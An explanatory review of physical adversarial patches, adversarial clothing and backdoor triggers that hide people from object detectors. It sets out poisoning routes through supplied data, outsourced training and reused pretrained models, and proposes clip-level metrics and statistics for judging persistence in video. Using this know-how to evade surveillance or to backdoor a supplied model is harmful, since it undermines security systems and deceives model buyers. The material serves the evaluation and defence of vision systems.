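# Testing Physical Adversarial and Backdoor Attacks on Vision Models in Video and Crowds

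## What are physical adversarial and backdoor attacks?

Physical adversarial attacks and backdoor attacks are two ways of making a computer vision model misread camera images. In a physical adversarial attack, a person wears or carries a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make an unaltered model fail. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the model's training so that it makes mistakes whenever a chosen object or pattern (the trigger), such as an ordinary T-shirt, is in view. The model behaves normally the rest of the time.

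Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on models that recognise faces, read road signs and find people in camera footage. For surveillance and self-driving cars, the most worrying result is that the model fails to detect a person. Attacks with this aim are called hiding attacks, or cloaking in some papers. The model scores hundreds of possible detections per image and discards most of them, so whether a hiding attack has worked on a given image depends on which detections the model keeps.

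### How a detector turns one image into boxes

A detector is a model that draws a labelled box around each object in a single image. It first produces a large, fixed number of candidate boxes. YOLOv2, a 2017 model that several early attacks targeted, divides its input image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*). It therefore produces 845 candidates whether the image shows a crowd or an empty car park. Each candidate has a confidence score, which *You Only Look Once* (Redmon et al., 2015), the paper that introduced YOLO, defined as the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by how well the box overlaps the true one.

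The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 16,000 pixels and jointly cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detector's box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33. A common cut-off for a valid detection is 0.5.

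Two filters then reduce the candidates to the boxes that a user sees. The first deletes every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, which the operator can choose. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. *MetaDetect* (2020) describes the standard pipeline, in which NMS only compares boxes with the same label, so a "chair" box cannot cause a "person" box to be deleted.

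A detector might produce four candidate boxes: three on one woman, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and one on the man beside her, with a score of 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 removes the 0.3 box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the 0.9 box and deletes the 0.8 box because the two cover nearly the same area. The man's box stays because it barely overlaps the woman's, so the detector outputs two people.

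To hide the woman, an attack has to eliminate all three of her boxes, because any one that remains counts as a detection. The result also depends on the threshold, and a pattern that succeeds at 0.5 may fail at 0.3. Even without an attack, NMS can drop a person who stands largely behind or in front of another, because their boxes overlap so much. This is one reason to also film the same scene without the pattern.

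Papers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested cases, typically frames, in which the attack has its intended effect. For example, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) counted a hiding attack as successful when the IoU between the detector's box and the wearer's true box was below 0.5.

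One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each one. This requires more computation but has generally given higher accuracy.

Detector designs keep changing, and attack research tends to run some years behind them. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most YOLO detectors still rely on NMS, while some newer ones, including their own, learn to output one box per object and skip that step. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimised adversarial clothing against YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, before trying it on other models.

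### What the attacker changes

During a physical adversarial or backdoor attack, someone carries an object past a camera without tampering with the camera or its software. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, use this to distinguish physical attacks from digital ones, in which the attacker edits the image file pixel by pixel. Adversarial and backdoor attacks differ in how the attacker prepares them.

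In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker leaves a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. A program tests a pattern on many pictures, adjusts it to move the model's scores in the desired direction, and repeats. Because the resulting pattern is fitted to that model's quirks, the attacker has limited control over how it looks, and it may have little effect on a model of a different design. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares adversarial inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models".

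In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks an object as the trigger, then uses altered or mislabelled training images, called poisoned images, to teach the model to respond to it. For a hiding attack, the poisoned images have labelled boxes around everyone except the person with the trigger. The model learns this exception, but its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes, so a buyer who tests it on such images will probably see nothing wrong. In a road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, a clean model averaged 90.0% accuracy and three backdoored models averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%. When stop signs carried the trigger, all three backdoored models classified more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs.

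Many everyday objects can serve as triggers, but some work less well than others. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects and planted backdoors in face recognition models. On one of their three networks, six of the objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, activated the backdoor in 98% to 100% of test photographs, while clip-on earrings did so in 69%. The researchers traced the earrings' lower success rate to their position at the edge of the face, since these models rely mostly on the centre.

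The price of this freedom is access to the training, and Ma and colleagues distinguish three routes to it.

- Supplied data. Companies often pay others to collect and label images, and a supplier can slip in poisoned ones. The attacker has no control over the training itself. Checking the images is expensive when each contains many objects, and one missing box looks like careless labelling.
- Outsourced training. The customer hands the whole job to a contractor, who can poison the data and also alter the training procedure.
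- A reused pretrained model. The attacker publishes a model that others download and adapt to their own task. Here the backdoor has to survive the retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model for American road signs on Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form.

It is hard to say in general how much data a supplier would need to poison. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used at most 200 poisoned images alongside a training set of about 600,000 in their tests with real glasses. Wenger and colleagues needed to poison 15% to 25% of their training data. Their training set was far smaller, which probably explains part of the difference.

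### Why a pattern can work as a file and fail on camera

On a computer, an adversarial pattern has exact colours and lies flat. A printer cannot reproduce some of those colours and shifts others. The pattern looks narrower from the side and covers only a handful of pixels from far away. Sun and shade change its brightness and contrast, folds in cloth bend it or hide parts of it, and the camera adds noise and blur. Each of these changes disturbs the pixel values the program computed. The list has been stable for years, and most of it appears again in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). In the experiments with printed posters and clothes in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), the patterns were weaker in front of a camera than in simulation, though performance in the two settings correlated well.

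*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The program simulates many ways a camera might see the pattern (turned, smaller, darker, noisier) and searches for the pattern with the best average result. For a hiding attack, let *p* be the pattern, *t* a viewing condition drawn at random from a chosen range, and *s*(*t*(*p*)) the detector's confidence that the person is present under that condition. The program searches for the *p* that minimizes the mean of *s*(*t*(*p*)).

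Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on 3D-printed objects and a classifier, a model that labels what a picture shows. The classifier labeled their altered turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and their altered baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

EOT has two weaknesses that matter for video. First, the simulated range only approximates real conditions, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged, and the method offers no assurance that an attack will work outside that range. Second, EOT optimises average performance, so a pattern could do very well overall and still fail whenever the wearer turns sideways. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial clothing became less effective in motion because it was optimised on individual frames, and they average over whole simulated walks instead.

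Backdoors can suffer from a similar gap when the attacker uses software to paste the trigger into the training images, though the evidence is mixed. According to the literature review in *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on backdoors in detectors, Doan and colleagues showed in 2024 that attacks with such triggers carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. But Wenger and colleagues found that real objects could set off backdoors trained with pasted-in pictures of them. The two findings may well be compatible, because Wenger and colleagues tested faces in portrait photographs, which are a much easier view than a sign seen from a moving car.

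### The cardboard patch and the Post-it note

The best-known hiding attack on a person detector is a printed cardboard square, about 40 centimetres across, that a person holds in front of their body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised the printed pattern against YOLOv2 in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same, whereas this pattern had to work on people who differ in build, clothing and posture.

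On a set of pedestrian photographs, the patch cut the detector's recall, the share of people it finds, from 100% to 26%. Recall started at 100% because Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as correct. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87%, so covering part of the body explains a little of the drop and the optimised pattern explains most of it. These patches were pasted into the photographs with software, but for the printed board the researchers gave no count, only a demonstration video and the remark that it seemed to work "quite well". They also noted that the board had to be in the right position and that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

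Thys and colleagues expected that a T-shirt could do the same job as their cardboard patch. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the cardboard pattern on a shirt, and it succeeded only 18% of the time. Thys and colleagues had simulated changes in rotation, size, noise and lighting for a flat patch, but a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. When Xu and colleagues also averaged over simulated wrinkles and printed colours, their shirt succeeded 57% of the time in front of a camera and 74% in digital tests.

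Backdoors with physical triggers are two years older. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took one photograph, which their backdoored model labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the same year, Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses and a pair of sunglasses as triggers for face recognition, so that the model would identify any wearer as a particular other person. Five friends wore each pair while the researchers photographed them from five angles, which gave 50 pictures. The attacker only had to supply training data, and other glasses never triggered the backdoor.

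### What a still image cannot show

All of these early backdoor results, and the recall figures for the cardboard patch, come from individual images, whereas a surveillance camera records video. If a detector misses someone in three out of four frames, the ASR is 75% whether the person goes undetected continuously for most of a walk across a car park or is detected again several times a second. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the identity later. A tracker may do this by linking detections across frames.

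A picture of one person with one pattern also leaves out bystanders, the people in view who do not carry the pattern. They can walk in front of the pattern and block it. The detector may also miss them, either because of the attack or because the bounding boxes overlap. A backdoor can also have false activations, in which something other than the intended trigger, such as a similar shirt on a stranger, sets off the effect.

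Success rates also varied between wearers. The experiment with glasses tested five people whose photographs the model had not seen in training. With the sunglasses, two of them reached a 100% success rate after only 40 poisoned images, while the other three stayed below that even after 200. Each rate is based on five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by 20 percentage points. That sample is too small to tell whether the difference came from the face, the fit of the glasses or chance.

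## How is an attack's success measured over a whole video?

The simplest way to score an attack on video is to treat each frame as a separate image and report the attack success rate (ASR) over all frames.

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) scored a backdoor triggered by a T-shirt this way. The tested frames should include only those in which the wearer is in view. If the wearer walks out of view after 150 frames of a 180-frame recording, the detector finds nobody in the last 30, and including those frames would wrongly count them as successes for the attack.

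ASR ignores the order of the frames, so it cannot measure persistence, meaning how long and how steadily the effect lasts across consecutive frames. In their survey of attacks on surveillance systems, Dela Cruz and colleagues set out five stages of testing, from digital images to cameras that combine visible light and heat. Success over many frames belongs to stage four. They find that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five.

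### Four measures for whole clips

Measures of an attack's success on video are based on clips. A clip is one continuous recording, such as a single walk past a camera. Zhou and colleagues, who made an adversarial outfit of shirt, trousers and hat, use three such measures.

The sequence-level attack success rate (SeqASR) is the share of successful frames in each clip, averaged over clips. For *n* clips with success shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

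SeqASR = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

An attack succeeds in a frame if the detector's confidence is below 0.3 or its box has an IoU below 0.1 with the person's true box. SeqASR averages the success rates of the clips, so every clip has the same weight, whatever its length. If an attack works in all 1,320 frames of a 22-second clip and in half of the 360 frames of a 6-second clip, pooling the frames gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, while SeqASR is 75%.

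Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, covers the moments that go worst for the attacker. It is the detector's mean confidence in the most detectable tenth of a clip's frames, again averaged over clips. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are a clip's confidence scores from highest to lowest, after a check that the boxes overlap the person, and *k* is a tenth of its frames:

CVaR of one clip = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) ÷ *k*

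A low CVaR is good for the attacker. In a 180-frame clip, *k* is 18 frames, or 0.3 seconds of footage at 60 frames per second.

The non-detection rate (NDR) is the share of clips in which no frame gives the person away:

NDR = clips whose highest confidence is below 0.3 and whose highest IoU is below 0.1 ÷ all clips

One clear detection is enough to fail a clip.

The longest unbroken run of undetected frames, unlike these three measures, depends on the order of frames within a clip. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filmed a standing pedestrian with a printed A4 sheet on the chest from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. With the researchers' own patch, the detector missed the pedestrian for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. The longest runs for three earlier patches were 5 to 12 frames, with the cardboard pattern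 by Thys and colleagues reaching 12.

At that speed a car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds and less than 80 centimetres in 12 frames. The gap's position matters as well as its length. The long gap began when the car was less than 4 metres from the person and lasted until the car reached them, whereas the same gap at 20 metres would have left room to brake. Because the longest run is a maximum, it also tends to grow with the amount of footage, so a fair comparison needs recordings of similar length.

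A hypothetical example with two adversarial shirts, each filmed in ten clips of 100 frames, shows how the measures differ. In each frame, the detector either finds the wearer with a confidence of 0.8 or draws no box. It finds the wearer of shirt A in every tenth frame of every clip. It finds the wearer of shirt B in every frame of one clip and never in the other nine.

| Measure | Question | Shirt A | Shirt B |
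|---|---|---|---|
| SeqASR | For how much of an average clip does the wearer go undetected? | 90% | 90% |
| CVaR | How confident is the detector at its best moments? | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| NDR | How often does the wearer get through a whole clip undetected? | 0% | 90% |
| Longest run | How long can the wearer go undetected without a break? | 9 frames | 100 frames |

Which shirt is the greater threat depends on how the camera system triggers an alarm. If one detection is enough, shirt A is useless and shirt B works nine times in ten. But some systems might wait for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms, and shirt A would never trigger an alarm in those systems.

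Some papers also report the detector's mean confidence. In real-world tests in *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), adversarial clothing lowered it from 0.84 to 0.39. That mean is hard to interpret by itself because it could come from a steady 0.39, in which case a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would report the wearer in every frame, or from long stretches near zero with peaks near 0.9.

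Another useful measure is how soon an attack takes effect. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026), a paper on models that trace an object's outline through a video, calls this latency and defines it as the position of the first failed frame relative to the length of the clip. At a building entrance, an otherwise successful attack could fail if it takes effect late, because the system would already have recorded the person.

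### The same garments at 86.2% and 39.6%

Zhou and colleagues printed their outfit on real fabric and filmed it from 12 directions, with two indoor and two outdoor clips per direction, for a total of 48 clips of about 180 frames each. Against YOLOv3, the outfit had a SeqASR of 86.2% and an NDR of 39.6%, or 19 of the 48 clips.

If every frame had an independent 86.2% chance of success, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be about 1 in 2.8 million (0.862^100). Yet the wearer stayed hidden throughout 19 of the clips, which were all longer than 100 frames, so the failures must have clustered in the other 29. With 19 clips at 100%, the other 29 must have averaged about 77% to give an overall mean of 86.2%. At that rate, the detector would find the wearer in about 41 frames of a 180-frame clip, or two thirds of a second.

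The clustering may be even stronger, because NDR is the stricter measure. Under SeqASR, the attack succeeds on a frame if either the confidence or the IoU is low, but under NDR it succeeds on a clip only if both stay low throughout. Some of the 29 clips could therefore have failed under NDR without containing any frames that fail under SeqASR.

Viewing direction is a plausible cause, because a pattern that works from the front but fails from the side would have nearly all its failures in the clips filmed from the side. For someone who has to pass a camera without a single detection, the relevant figure is 39.6%, and relying on the 86.2% would give them false confidence.

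### Why 10,700 frames may be worth only 32

At 60 frames per second, consecutive frames are 17 milliseconds apart, so the person, clothes, background and light are the same and the pose has barely changed. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, so the extra frame adds very little information. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who share a clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which a clinic's patients are all identical and measuring one of them is as good as measuring all.

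The standard correction uses the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), which for video is the correlation between frames of one clip. It equals the variance between clips divided by the total variance. At 0, frames from the same clip are no more alike than frames from different clips. At 1, every frame in a clip has the same outcome. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the formulas for groups of equal size *m*:

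design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = total observations ÷ design effect

In their example, four doctors recruit 32 patients each. An ICC of only 0.017 reduces the 128 patients to the equivalent of 84.

The design effect is far larger for video because *m* is so large. In the main test by Ma and colleagues, 16 clips counted towards the ASR, averaging about 670 frames each and totalling about 10,700. If the ICC were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 669 × 0.5 = 335.5, and the frames would carry as much information as about 32 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent frames would be about 158 with an ICC of 0.1 and about 18 with an ICC of 0.9.

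These clips ranged from 6 to 22 seconds, so using the average for *m* is generous. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends the average when group sizes vary little and the largest group's size as the conservative choice. Using the largest size here would cut the 32 to about 16.

Zhou and colleagues' results give some idea of a realistic ICC. With 19 clips at 100% and 29 that average 77%, the ICC cannot be much below 0.1, even if those 29 clips all had the same rate. Their roughly 8,600 frames are then equivalent to at most about 440 independent frames.

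Adding frames to each clip barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of clips divided by the ICC. With an ICC of 0.5, filming the same 16 clips at twice the frame rate leaves it at about 32, while filming 32 clips doubles it to about 64.

The number of clips also limits what a perfect score can show. Suppose an attack hides its wearer throughout each of 16 independent clips. If the true failure rate per clip is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^16, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 17%. At 95% confidence, then, the attack could still fail in up to about 17% of clips. Treating the 10,700 frames as independent would give a misleadingly precise upper limit of 0.03% per frame. Lowering the per-clip limit below 5% would take 59 clips without a failure.

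By the same calculation, the 19 hidden clips out of 48 are compatible with a true NDR between about 27% and 54%.

Even these calculations assume that the clips are independent, which may not be true. Killip and colleagues describe data with three levels, in which patients are grouped by doctor and doctors by practice. In video tests, frames are similarly grouped by clip, and clips by wearer and location. Sixteen clips of one person in one car park are good evidence of how well the attack works for that person there, but weak evidence of how well it works for anyone else.

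### How thresholds change the result

Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box around only the head and shoulders, 100 pixels wide and 60 high. The IoU is 6,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.3. The attack succeeds under the 0.5 rule used by Ma and colleagues. It fails under the 0.1 rule used by Zhou and colleagues if the detector's confidence is at least 0.3. A guard watching the screen would see a box on a person. The two papers' success rates are not directly comparable because their rules differ.

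Cao and colleagues argue that the 0.5 rule exaggerates the danger, since a self-driving car would also brake if it detected only the upper half of a pedestrian. They observed that a patch can break one box into several overlapping fragments, none of which reaches 0.5, even though the detector has clearly detected a person. They instead count an image as a success only if it contains at least one person whom no box touches.

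On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, one of their patches had an average ASR of 54.6% across seven detectors, but only 17.4% under the zero-overlap rule. That rule can be too strict. In a crowd, a bystander's box may overlap the hidden person, and the attack then counts as a failure even though the detector missed that person.

Zhou and colleagues tested their choice of threshold on simulated clips of their garments. The last column below is the remainder, the average share of frames in which the attack failed.

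| IoU threshold | SeqASR | Frames in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 3.7% |

On a fixed set of frames, a higher threshold can only raise the score, because it turns some detections into misses. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 added only about two points here, so the headline result depends little on that choice. Most of the change came between 0.01 and 0.1, from boxes that barely touched the person. For the four earlier attacks in the same comparison, the score varied by one to five points across the whole range of thresholds. One of the four dropped by 0.2 points when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.3, which is impossible on identical frames, so differences that small are probably noise.

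The confidence threshold also matters, and CVaR is helpful because it does not depend on where the operator sets it. The real garments had a CVaR of 51.6%. The 19 hidden clips were all below 30%, so the other 29 must have averaged at least 66%. An operator who raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would still detect the wearer in many of those 29 clips.

### Control recordings

Detectors miss people even without an attack, so a success rate needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is a recording of the same person walking the same route in ordinary clothes. If the detector misses that person in 10% of frames in ordinary clothes and 86% in the adversarial garment, the garment raises the miss rate by 76 percentage points.

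Cao and colleagues used a blank sheet of paper, which also covers part of the chest, as their control. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9. The researchers made both recordings with the same person, car and camera, on the same road and within the same time window. They acknowledge that the background, light and exact position of the car could still vary.

A patch of random noise, like the one Thys and colleagues used, is a better control for a printed pattern. Cao and colleagues tested such patches digitally on eight sets of photographs and found that the patches met the study's zero-overlap rule in 16% to 23% of images, depending on the detector. On YOLOv5, the cardboard pattern met the rule in 25% of images, barely more than the 22% for noise.

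Backdoor tests also need a clean model run on the same clip as a control. If the clean model also loses the wearer in a dark corner, those frames are not evidence that the backdoor worked. Running both models on both this clip and the plain-clothes recording gives four combinations.

| | Plain clothes | Trigger T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary misses | Misses because the shirt itself is hard to see |
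| Backdoored model | Misses because the tampering damaged the model in general | Misses from the backdoor, plus all of the above |

Ma and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models on a standard set of photographs. The two versions of YOLOv3 scored 86.19 and 86.14 on a common accuracy measure, which is good evidence that the backdoor did not damage the model's general performance. But their table of success rates for the video clips lists only backdoored models, so it does not show how often a clean model would have missed the same wearer. They also filmed people in the same shirt in other colours. The backdoored models still detected them, so the shirt's cut or logo is unlikely to explain the missed detections.

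*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* measures success only on frames that the model handled correctly without the attack, and counts a frame as failed if the attack lowers its score by at least half. This comparison is possible when the attacker edits a video file, because every frame exists with and without the attack. It would also work for backdoors, since a tester can run the clean and the backdoored model on the same file.

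Testers can't pair footage this way for a printed garment, because they can't film the same moment with the wearer in two different shirts. They have to compare separate walks instead, and they need several in each type of clothing to tell the garment's effect from ordinary variation. Alternating between plain and adversarial clothes helps keep changes in weather or light from favouring either type.

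## Do adversarial patches and clothing keep working from frame to frame?

### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

The debate about moving cameras began with road signs. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Jiajun Lu and colleagues, argued that a moving camera defeats adversarial road signs because a car sees each sign from many distances and angles as it approaches.

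Two other groups showed that a pattern could work across many views. Athalye and colleagues did so with their 3D-printed turtle. Evtimov and colleagues made a model misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, according to the literature review in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022). But both groups attacked classifiers, whereas Lu's objection was about detectors, which also have to find the object.

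*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The paper argued that detectors should be harder to fool because a detector has to search for its own bounding box and cannot place it very accurately, which is likely to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. The patterns worked digitally across whole image sequences, though only with large changes to the image, and the researchers also made physical objects that fooled detectors.

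Later tests showed that some patterns still work when the camera moves. The test closest to the original dispute is the driving test by Cao and colleagues, in which a patch hid a pedestrian from an approaching car for 2.3 seconds, but only within 4 metres. The 2017 objection therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that each pattern works over a limited range of views. How dangerous a pattern is depends on how wide that range is.

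### Five attacks on the same simulated walks

The most detailed evidence on whole clips comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared their adversarial outfit with four earlier attacks in simulation. Each clip has 218 frames and shows a computer-generated man walking in simulated cloth. They tested each attack with every combination of four camera elevations, 36 directions around the man and three backgrounds, which gives 432 clips per attack and 2,160 in total.

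AdvGAN is a patch made by a generative model and meant to look natural. AdvTexture, by Hu and colleagues, is a repeating pattern that can cover a whole garment, and AdvCaT is clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage. FnFAttack was originally a method for disrupting trackers. The table shows the results against YOLOv3 on three measures, which are the average share of successful frames per clip (SeqASR), the detector's confidence in its best tenth of frames (CVaR) and the share of clips without a single detection (NDR).

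| Attack | SeqASR | CVaR | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 40.9% | 85.3% | 4.2% |
| AdvTexture | 80.7% | 48.5% | 36.8% |
| AdvCaT | 40.8% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| FnFAttack | 28.6% | 91.2% | 2.8% |
| New outfit, simulated | 94.7% | 22.0% | 73.6% |
| New outfit, real clips | 86.2% | 51.6% | 39.6% |

AdvTexture hid the walker in four fifths of frames, but throughout little more than a third of clips. When the new outfit moves from simulation to the real world, its SeqASR drops by 8.5 points and its NDR by 34. A simulation can therefore predict the frame-level result fairly well but greatly overestimate persistence.

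Zhou and colleagues also plotted the detector's confidence over one longer simulated walk of 327 frames. Confidence stayed near zero throughout with their outfit, swung repeatedly between low and high values with AdvTexture, and fluctuated even more with the other three attacks.

This plot shows persistence more directly than anything else in the study, but it covers a single simulated clip. The walking animation also repeats every 109 frames, so the man goes through the same cycle of poses three times. The researchers had optimised their outfit on that cycle, an advantage that the four earlier attacks did not have.

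### Was the comparison fair?

The camera's elevation strongly affected the ranking. The table shows SeqASR at each of the four elevations.

| Attack | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 22.5% | 38.5% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| AdvTexture | 67.1% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| AdvCaT | 21.0% | 40.3% | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| FnFAttack | 7.3% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 52.5% |
| New outfit | 87.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

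Zhou and colleagues optimised their outfit for this range of 40 to 70 degrees. Hu and colleagues tested AdvTexture with a camera 1.38 metres above the ground, roughly chest height, and AdvCaT's original tests were near eye level. Raised cameras are reasonable for a study of surveillance, but the comparison does not show that the older attacks fail in the conditions they were designed for.

Independent results confirm that AdvCaT works less well when the camera is higher. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) placed a computer-generated person in thousands of street scenes and varied the vertical viewing angle. AdvCaT hid the person in 47% of images at 5 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees. An unoptimised random camouflage pattern hid the person in 24% and 16%, so AdvCaT had no advantage at 30 degrees.

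It is also unclear how Zhou and colleagues measured the angles in their comparison. In their real recordings, the camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and the walker started 3 metres away. A camera in that position looks down at the walker's waist at about 30 degrees, but the paper gives the elevation as 65 degrees, plus or minus 10. The numbers would fit if the researchers measured from the vertical. Their "70 degrees" would then be only 20 degrees above the horizontal, which would explain why all four older attacks do best there.

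If 70 degrees instead means a camera almost overhead, the detector may miss many people from that view whatever they wear, and FnFAttack's 52.5% could be largely ordinary misses. The comparison has no simulated walker in plain clothes, which would have helped to separate those misses from any caused by the attack.

Two other differences favour the new outfit. First, it includes a hat, and without the hat its SeqASR in simulation is 70.9%, below AdvTexture's 80.7%. Hu and colleagues made AdvTexture into T-shirts, skirts and dresses, so the new outfit's lead may come largely from covering the head. Second, Zhou and colleagues optimised FnFAttack against a different detector, YOLOX. FnFAttack scored 40.5% on YOLOX and 29.3% on YOLOv3 in the same test.

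How a pattern covers the body can matter more than its design. In digital tests against YOLOv5, Wang and colleagues found that AdvTexture succeeded in 39.1% of images as a single patch and in 96.9% when repeated across all the clothing. Their own camouflage, AdvTiles, succeeded in 97.5%, far more than the AdvTexture patch but about the same as AdvTexture covering the whole body.

Zhou and colleagues filmed only their own outfits. Their comparison is good evidence that the new outfit works better than the older attacks in their simulated walks, but it doesn't directly test how the five would rank in front of a real camera.

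### What optimising for the whole walk adds

Zhou and colleagues compared four versions of the new outfit in real recordings, filming 48 clips of each (192 in total, which the main text of their paper rounds to 200). They optimised the full version over a whole simulated walk at once, giving more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. The other three versions each leave out one part of the method: the hat, the optimisation over whole walks or the simulation of moving cloth.

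| Version | SeqASR, simulated | SeqASR, real | NDR, simulated | NDR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% (19 clips) |
| No hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% (6 clips) |
| Optimised frame by frame | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% (2 clips) |
| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% (1 clip) |

Without optimisation over whole walks, the outfit still hid its wearer in 71.3% of frames, but it hid them throughout only 2 of 48 clips, versus 19 when it was optimised that way. If the clips were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This is the best evidence so far that a high success rate on single frames does not ensure persistence, and that an attacker has to optimise for it specifically.

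The differences among the three weaker versions are much less certain, since they rest on one, two and six clips. If each version was a single printed outfit, it is also unclear how far the result generalises, because part of the gap could come from print quality or luck in the optimisation. Printing each version several times would show how much.

AdvTexture's simulated NDR of 36.8% may not carry over to real video. The frame-by-frame version did slightly better in simulation, with 43.1%, but almost never lasted through a real clip. AdvTexture was also optimised on individual images and might do equally badly, but confirming this would require real recordings under the same protocol.

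### What other studies count as a physical test

Most studies of adversarial clothing and patches include a test with a real camera, but these tests differ so much in design that their success rates measure different things.

| Study | What the researchers filmed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Three people turning slowly, 2 m from the camera; 32 frames from each of six videos per garment | Share of sampled frames, averaged over nine confidence thresholds | 74% for a T-shirt |
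| Cheng and colleagues | Three people at 1.5 to 4.5 m, some with hands over the pattern; 36 frames per video | Share of sampled frames | 91% for clothing, averaged over conditions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Walks filmed from 12 directions; 48 clips of about 180 frames | Share of frames and share of whole clips | 86% of frames, 40% of clips |
| Cao and colleagues | One person standing still as a car approaches at about 7 km/h | Longest unbroken run without a detection | 2.3 seconds, within 4 m |
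| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | A 24 cm patch at three distances up to 1.5 m and three angles up to 30° | Share of 20 trials per combination | Strongest at 1 to 1.5 m and from the front |
| Wang and colleagues | Camouflage clothing filmed from all sides | Success rate at each angle | Above 90% at most angles |

Only two of the tests, one by Zhou and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues, measure what happens over consecutive frames. Hu and colleagues took 32 frames from each slow turn, or about one every 11 degrees if evenly spaced. This sampling suits a test of viewing angles and avoids counting near-identical frames, but a detector could find the wearer several times between two sampled frames without affecting the score.

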